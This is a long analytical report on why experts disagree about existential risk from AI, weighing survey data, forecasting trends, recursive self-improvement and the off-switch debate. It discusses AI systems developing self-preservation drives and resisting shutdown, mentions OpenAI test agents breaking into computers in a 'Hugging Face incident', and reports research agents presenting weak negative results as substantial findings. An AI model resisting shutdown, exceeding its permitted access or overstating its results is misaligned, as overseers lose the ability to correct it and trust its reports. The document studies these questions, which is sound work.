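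People who doubt that AI poses an existential risk soon can still think the risk is serious in the long run. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from an organisation that gives career advice, describes work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A hospital choosing software can ignore a risk that is several centuries away, but a foundation that funds basic research might have reason to consider it, particularly if the research would take decades.

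### Differences between the groups

The group means come from very few people. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Those percentages don't give whole numbers of people out of 111, but they do out of 86, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers, so about 25 respondents probably skipped the question. The means in the table are consistent with 14 industry respondents and only 7 safety researchers.

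Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, by 0.30 of a point. If one of the 14 industry respondents had answered "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree", nearly all of that difference would have disappeared. This survey is therefore not good evidence that industry is more sceptical than academia.

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss in the same way. They differed from the academics by 1.70 points on whether the risks are overstated. But most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for Field's survey and, like the summit attendees, had chosen to work on these risks.

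The groups were much closer on self-preservation. All three leaned towards agreeing that such drives will emerge in advanced systems, and their means differed by at most 0.36 of a point. But the safety researchers' mean agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving system was more than 1.4 points below that of both other groups. If that pattern held in a larger sample, the groups would disagree less about whether advanced systems will resist people than about whether the resistance would work. Of the four links in the argument for existential risk, their disagreement would then be nearer the fourth, whether anyone stops the system in time, than the second.

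### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. Yampolskiy makes the same claim more strongly, saying that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and stay unconvinced. He compares an AI researcher's opinion on safety to a cement expert's opinion on where to put the emergency exits. If they are right, an organisation could discount much professional doubt, so the evidence is worth examining carefully.

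Many respondents did not know AI safety terms. Some 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. But 43% had also at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so many were unfamiliar with terms from their own field too. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected AI systems to develop self-preservation drives, the best-known example of instrumental convergence, although far fewer knew the term well.

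According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who said they knew the concept well or a fair amount. The share who had heard of it must be at least 37%, because the other 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew no more.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of -0.23. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field concludes that the correlation is strong, but it is weak by any usual standard.

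Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But 23% of 111 people is about 26, and 15% of those is four. The familiar group probably included the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed with the statement, given their mean of 1.29. Without them, the figure would be four out of 19, or 21%. This is still lower than 41%, but part of the original gap reflects the views of safety researchers rather than the effect of reading on everyone else.

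The correlation also doesn't show whether familiarity or worry came first. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording and the date also differed, but the study lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap. If a similar process affects who reads papers on alignment, familiarity would correlate with worry even if the papers had never persuaded anyone.

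Field also ran an experiment, which in principle avoids this problem. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random:

- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies;
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future;
- a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, as a baseline.

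Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two sides have robust worldviews, but the experiment may simply have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the excerpts took less than five minutes to read. The result is poor evidence either way on whether information changes minds.

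Gates interviewed the researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and about half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs when Gates wrote to them five or six months later. A long conversation may do more than an excerpt, though people tend to be polite to an interviewer, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry. The interviews also give some reason to doubt that the vocabulary matters much. Of the 55 researchers who at some point accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems will dangerously fail to do exactly what their designers intended, 30 had never heard of AI alignment.

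Yampolskiy quotes a post in which LeCun, a leading AI researcher, describes the claim that a robot told to fetch coffee might stop people from switching it off. LeCun then rejects the claim because the robot's designers would have to be both brilliant and extremely careless. He understands the argument for instrumental convergence, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain his objection to it. Unfamiliarity probably does explain some doubt among people who have never had reason to look into the subject, and a decision-maker can easily check by asking a colleague to state the argument before criticising it.

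### Habit, distance and interest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whom Field quotes, offers a different explanation. He distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety from a philosophical one. Engineers begin with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to grow. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology.

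Two of Field's respondents show how people with these habits talk past each other. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The other named the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models, and both statements could be true.

The engineer's habit works well for most technical problems, where predictions about unbuilt systems are usually wrong. Its weakness is that engineers who follow it notice a new kind of behaviour only once some system shows it. If habit explains much of the doubt, engineers should become more worried as existing systems behave worse, even if nobody teaches them the literature. Field published the survey in January 2025, well before the Hugging Face incident, so repeating it now would be a fair test of this explanation.

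Distance from the technology may also matter. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the development of guidance systems for nuclear missiles, described what he called a "certainty trough". The people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weak points, and outsiders opposed to the programme were doubtful too. Confidence was highest among people in between, who were committed to the technology but had not done the technical work themselves. In AI, these would be people such as product managers and consultants. If the same pattern holds, they will be the most certain that AI systems are under control. Field's survey can't test this, because its industry category covers engineers and researchers.

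Yampolskiy lists conflict of interest and unfamiliarity among several causes of doubt. He argues that people whose salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe or need regulation. Field's data fit this explanation. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" had a mean of 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it had a mean of 1.8. But the belief could just as well lead to the preference, since a person who sincerely believes in the off switch has less reason to delay. Industry respondents were also the least likely of the three groups to call safety work a waste of time, which counts against a simple explanation based on self-interest.

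Self-interest also affects people who worry about existential risk from AI. A safety researcher whose grants depend on the risk being taken seriously has a stake in the debate, and so does Yampolskiy, who has built a career on the subject. An organisation can reasonably ask anyone with a stake, on either side, for evidence it can check without trusting them.

### Where the public arguments diverge

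All these explanations concern what makes people doubt. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead asked at which step the two sides' arguments diverge. They used material from April 2018 to March 2026 from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and company founders.

The researchers had two language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks, and a third compare the summaries and merge them. The models then broke every argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises that the guest had left unstated. They sorted the premises into five types:

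- facts, about what is or was the case;
- forecasts, about what will happen;
- causal claims, about what leads to what;
- values, about what is good or bad;
- definitions.

On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, they judged that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. For those pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other, then checked whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A contradiction that would remain counts as a root disagreement.

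The paper compares the views of LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would let developers add safeguards step by step, as engineers did with turbojets. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The model-generated analysis lists seven contradictions between them and attributes four, including the one between the turbojet and perpetual motion analogies, to their disagreement about gradual arrival. It classifies that disagreement as a root, along with two others: whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

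On average across all the pairs, 40.1% of root disagreements were causal, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% about facts, 11.1% about values and the remaining 4% about definitions. Factual claims made up 38.6% of the premises in these arguments, so there would have been twice as many disagreements about facts if disagreements had followed what the guests talked about. Forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises, so they caused far more than their share of the disagreements.

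The main arguments in the interviews resemble Field's statements. Ten of the optimists' arguments were that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence, and six were that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it and it did not evolve. The pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Koçak and colleagues describe the divide as design versus emergence, or whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate or a process that develops in ways they cannot foresee. Field had used a questionnaire and found two similar clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. The similar results from two such different methods are some reason to believe that the division is real.

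### How far to trust the percentages

The podcast's host chooses the guests, many of whom are famous for their opinions, so they don't represent the whole profession. The podcast also leaves out the engineers and managers whom the surveys miss. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, so a different guest list could have changed the balance of opinion. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what people say in an interview may differ from what persuaded them.

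The percentages depend heavily on the language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about that step. But models also wrote the summaries, and the paper describes no comparable human check of how the models located and classified the disagreements, which produced the percentages. The types of disagreement also overlap. For example, the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy treats the question of whether past countermeasures are a guide to AI as factual, although historical records could not answer it.

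The 11.1% for values needs the most caution because the method removes much of the disagreement about priorities before counting begins. A person can consistently believe that AI might cause extinction and that present harms should be funded first, so the models would not count two speakers as disagreeing if each held one of these views. The method handles doubts such as "nobody can know" only slightly better because, as the researchers concede, their scheme has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence. The result therefore applies to people who contradict each other about the risk itself, among whom values seem to matter less than expectations about how the technology will behave.

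This is mildly encouraging for decision-makers, because evidence can bear on such expectations. Koçak and colleagues think that forecasts can improve as events unfold and that research can narrow causal disputes, but that conflicts over values need negotiation. They add that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, yet their views hardly converged. An organisation has an easier task than those experts because it only has to judge the evidence, without persuading anyone.

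| Objection | Kind of dispute | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to matter now | Forecast | Growth in the length of task that AI systems complete unaided; how earlier dated forecasts turned out |
| Existing methods will not produce AGI | Causal | Whether systems built with those methods keep improving at research they have not seen before |
| AI systems are tools without goals | Causal | Experiments and incidents that show whether systems pursue things nobody asked for |
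| People can always switch them off | Causal | Shutdown tests on capable systems; drills that time how long staff need to find and stop every copy |
| Developers and defensive AI will keep up | Causal | How many serious failures testing catches before release; whether fixes arrive before the damage |
| The risks are overstated | Depends on the speaker | None until the speaker gives an outcome, a date and a probability |
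| Present harms deserve the money first | Values, partly causal | What each kind of work achieves per pound; the rest is a judgement about whom to help |
| Nobody can know the size of the risk | What counts as evidence | The same forecasters' accuracy on questions with known answers, which helps but can't settle it |

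## Testing the objection that dangerous systems are far off or will spread slowly

Many of Field's respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. This could mean either that present methods will never produce systems with the abilities the argument for existential risk requires, or that even very capable systems will change the world slowly, because organisations, laws and safety rules limit how fast they spread.

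The objection that dangerous systems are far off and the objection that they will spread slowly need separate tests. An AI system that completes a week's programming unaided is strong evidence against the first but hardly affects the second. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have made the best-known case for slow change, complain that people confuse the two. Interest in their work rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that readers won over by the disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis.

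### Whether present methods will stall

LeCun has argued for years that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work that would let them predict the results of their actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, points to their unreliability and has long expected diminishing returns from larger models. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI.

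These criticisms support each other. A system that can't foresee consequences makes mistakes, and on a long task the mistakes accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures aren't corrected, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. By this reasoning, AI systems should have remained limited to short tasks.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Clark co-founded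 Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 12-hour result, but the measurements are METR's. METR's researchers attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes. Calculations that only add up the chance of error at each step leave out this recovery.

The direction of the trend is more certain than the exact values. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. In the revised series, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about one month's progress at that pace.

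The bigger problem is that METR's measurements have an upper limit. The tasks in the original set took people at most 16 hours, and METR calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in spring 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the curve on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* flattened now, that might show only that METR lacked long enough tasks.

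The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, does not depend on those tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

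Two older versions of the objection have therefore failed. Language models can carry out long chains of steps, and their progress did not end with GPT-4. LeCun could still be right that AGI needs a different design. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all its original tasks involved software or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. But a system does not need to understand the physical world to break into computers, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

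### What current systems still do badly

The complaint about reliability has held up better than the prediction of a plateau. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan describes how his team at Princeton University measured reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could safely give the first kind of agent the tasks it always gets right, but couldn't let the second work unsupervised on any task. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguishes between the two.

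The team therefore measured four things besides accuracy:

- whether an agent gives the same result on repeated attempts;
- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings;
- whether it can tell that it has failed;
- whether people can repair the damage when it does fail.

Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is shorter than its 50% horizon, but an 80% success rate is ambiguous in the same way as the 70% in Narayanan's example. The 80% horizon has been growing too. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it was doubling about every four months, so requiring 80% success looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier.

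How well unreliability protects people from misuse of AI depends on whether the user can tolerate failures. A hospital can't use an agent that gets one prescription in five wrong, but a criminal who runs an agent against a thousand companies can accept 990 failures. Unreliability would protect people better against an AI system that needed a long secret plan to succeed the first time, because a failed attempt would probably alert them.

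The other surviving version of the objection concerns work with no obvious measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

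The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers, but their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as substantial findings. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the reasons the human reviewers later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

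Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators, who specialise in evaluating AI, what would happen. Nine of the eleven who answered one question underestimated the agents' engineering ability. They expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. The group was closer on the final result, with a median forecast of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

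Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions, which could have biased them. The scores were low enough that bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, and another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. But developers have released stronger models since, so the experiment is weak evidence about what agents can do at the end of 2026.

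In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Tom Reed makes a related argument about fields other than AI research. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Carlsmith's first premise requires systems to be skilled in strategy and persuasion as well as engineering. If Reed is right, systems could become excellent programmers long before they could outmanoeuvre a government.

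However, persuasion may be a poor example for the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, lists these among the predictions that have proved false or soon will. The dispute over persuasion depends partly on what counts as acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do that willingly.

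### The case that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. "Normal" in the title means that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can and should keep control of it.

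They divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then develop applications, such as a coding agent or a tool for reading scans. In the third stage, adoption, people and organisations begin to use the applications. In the keynote, Narayanan adds a fourth and slowest stage, adaptation, in which organisations rebuild their work around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

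Each stage has its own obstacles. A game-playing program such as AlphaZero can master chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through experience, but they needed more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would come too late to help.

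Adapting to a technology can take even longer. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric generator until about 40 years later, when they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

This history leads Narayanan and Kapoor to lower their estimate of catastrophic risk, because they think the danger comes mainly from deployment, not development. A misaligned system can do little until someone gives it power, and organisations usually test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. The argument mostly weakens the third of the four links, because gaining power takes a long time, but it also suggests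 that people have a better chance at the fourth.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They give no probability and don't mean that the risk is negligible. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

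The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think needs separate analysis, so a board member who cites the essay against every kind of AI catastrophe is claiming more than they do. Their argument about gradual trust works only if good behaviour on minor tasks predicts good behaviour on important ones. They recognise that a system might behave well only until it has power, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI.

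### What the adoption figures show

Usage data support the claim that AI will spread slowly, at least in ordinary companies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

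Measured by the share of Americans using it, generative AI spread faster than personal computers, which had reached 20% three years after the first mass-market computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that opening a free chatbot is much easier than buying a computer, so a fair comparison would count hours of use.

Software development is the hardest case for the view that AI will spread slowly, because programmers took it up so quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But much more code need not mean much more useful software. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did that first third instantly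 and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

A bank or hospital therefore has good reason to expect gradual change in its own operations, but much less reason to expect it in the threats it faces, because criminals don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce to adopt AI.

The Hugging Face incident is also a problem for the view that danger comes from deployment. OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible, and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a test is already a deployment if the agents can reach the internet, and that the answer is better security. But that reply means that slow adoption by customers does not protect anyone from what happens inside a laboratory.

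### Use inside AI laboratories

AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers to adopt it. Many people who worry about existential risk expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously and says his framework holds unless some such discontinuity arrives. He also warns that the term covers everything from a system that automatically tries small changes and keeps those that work, as researchers' software has done for years, to AI that replaces the creativity of the whole worldwide research community.

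The companies' own figures show heavy use. Cunningham and colleagues cite several:

- Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, in the company's documentation for Mythos Preview.
- Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, while models from 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

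None of these directly measures how much faster research is advancing. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. They note that an influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The growth in OpenAI's computing share shows that the company values the help, since it could have used the processors for something else, but it doesn't show how much research the help produced.

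In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually an optimist, expects very rapid progress but no runaway process. He argues that data from OpenAI show AI can automate only short parts of the research process. Each improvement also becomes harder to find, so further acceleration needs ever more money and computing power. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but concedes that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

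### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues make the same question precise. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. It would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

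1. **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** This is about 6.5, meaning that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and nobody has measured it well.

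The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and made them four times as productive 16 points later. That is a gain of about 9% per point if spread evenly. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with those figures gives the first two rows below.

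| Assumed productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (above 1 sustains itself) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 9% | 0.56 |

With the lower estimates, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. With Anthropic's estimate, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Whether the possibility seems remote or near therefore depends in large part on how far to believe engineers' reports about their own work.

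The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But the threshold could also be higher than 15%. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, given OpenAI's heavy use of AI for coding. If algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research is below 1, which raises the threshold.

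A loop that can't sustain itself may still speed up progress considerably while companies keep adding money and processors, so its weakness matters mainly if those inputs run short. Cunningham and colleagues list several ways that could happen, including limits on power and capital, a shortage of good data, and local opposition, which helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

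### Evidence since September 2026

Since Naam and Cunningham published their estimates in September, METR has reported on AI research inside Anthropic, using data that the company has not made public. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the report. METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

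This weakens one of Naam's arguments, that the rate of progress shows no sign of rising. But METR calls its 80% a guess, and METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index, which outsiders cannot check. *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* adds that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Its author, Woodhouse, was promoting a video he had made for an advocacy group, so Anthropic's own statement would be a better source for that figure.

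The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but doubt that an explosion is likely. They find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last (Noahpinion also summarises their analysis). This finding is compatible with METR's report, because AI can speed up research even as the remaining discoveries require more resources.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Kirgis and colleagues about what AI research requires. He thinks it resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving, by his account, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In both fields, he argues, a persistent system can try many promising ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents gave up promising ideas too early, but they concede that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended research. If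 AI development consists mostly of improving numbers that a computer can check, poor judgement about research questions may slow it very little.

Expert opinion does not settle this. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Saying that it "could" is a weak claim, and Naam would also accept it, since he allows that he may be wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes several forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report, and complains that they should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

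### Where faster AI research would be felt first

Narayanan argues that even if the loop does become self-sustaining, much of the world would still move slowly, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and a better model can't make patients respond sooner. Reed's argument about practice leads to a similar conclusion for skills that AI systems can't rehearse on a computer.

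Cunningham and colleagues also expect any early acceleration to be narrow, with the fastest gains in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. They allow that a narrow system might discover a method that improves AI much more broadly. Even without such a discovery, AI could improve quickly at finding and exploiting software flaws, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. A hospital could have only months to prepare for a new kind of attack on its records, even if it takes twenty years to change how its doctors use AI.

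## Testing the objection that AI systems are tools that can be switched off

Some practitioners expect very capable AI soon but aren't worried, because they expect people to stay in charge of it. They argue that software has no drives of its own and so no reason to resist its users, that someone can turn a system off if it misbehaves anyway, and that failures will start small, so developers will have time to correct them.

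The parts of the objection need separate tests, because a person can stop believing one and still believe the others. An engineer who thinks an AI system might pursue something nobody intended can still believe that people could switch it off. The claim about drives concerns the second of the four links in the argument for existential risk (unintended aims), while the claims about shutdown and correction concern the fourth (whether anyone stops the system in time).

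### The case for staying in control

LeCun has made versions of all three claims. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 article about his views as a source for the claim that an AI system has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself.

He also expects defences to keep up. Koçak and colleagues found several arguments for this in his podcast interview. He argues that an AI system built to manipulate people would have to get past each person's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, with no single advance ending the contest, and that discoveries in AI spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead.

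This forecast is reasonable for fraud and ordinary hacking, where defenders can sometimes fail and recover. It is weaker for a disaster that allows no recovery, because even a filter that stops 99% of spam lets some through. The defence also works only if the assistant does what its owner intends, which is the point in dispute.

Other sceptics emphasise how many chances people would have to step in. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and collect several versions. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer is simply not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen, so it would have reason to keep us alive until the whole economy ran without us. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's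 parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

### Why a system without instincts might resist

In the standard reply, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These drives follow from having a goal and being good at reaching it, as instrumental convergence predicts, and require no feeling or instinct.

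Applied to shutdown, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve it.
2. It can work out that a shutdown would get in the way of the goal.
3. It has some means of preventing the shutdown, at a cost smaller than the gain.
4. Nothing else in its goals or training outweighs that gain.

If all four premises are true, the system will resist being switched off. A sceptic who says that AI systems are tools is denying the first premise, and is right about much existing software. A spreadsheet has no goal, and a chess program has one but has no information about its power supply.

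Language models are a harder case because, as Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, they are not very goal-directed on their own, but developers build them into agents. A user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the results to the model. The product a company buys can therefore be more than a tool even if the model inside it is only a tool. Tarsney expects developers to keep building such agents because a system that carries out long plans unaided can replace paid work.

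The first premise is an idealisation even for agents. Tarsney's proofs assume a system that always picks the action with the highest expected value, but he doubts the common claim that any highly optimised system must behave this way. A real agent may pursue its objective inconsistently or drop it halfway through. That makes the argument less certain as a prediction, though an inconsistent system isn't necessarily safe.

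### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Much of the philosophical criticism concerns the fourth premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help with many goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for existential risk depends on the third and strongest claim, that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

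Thorstad grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, since even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But a catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, and he finds no example that comes close. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad thinks a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make that kind of mistake. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

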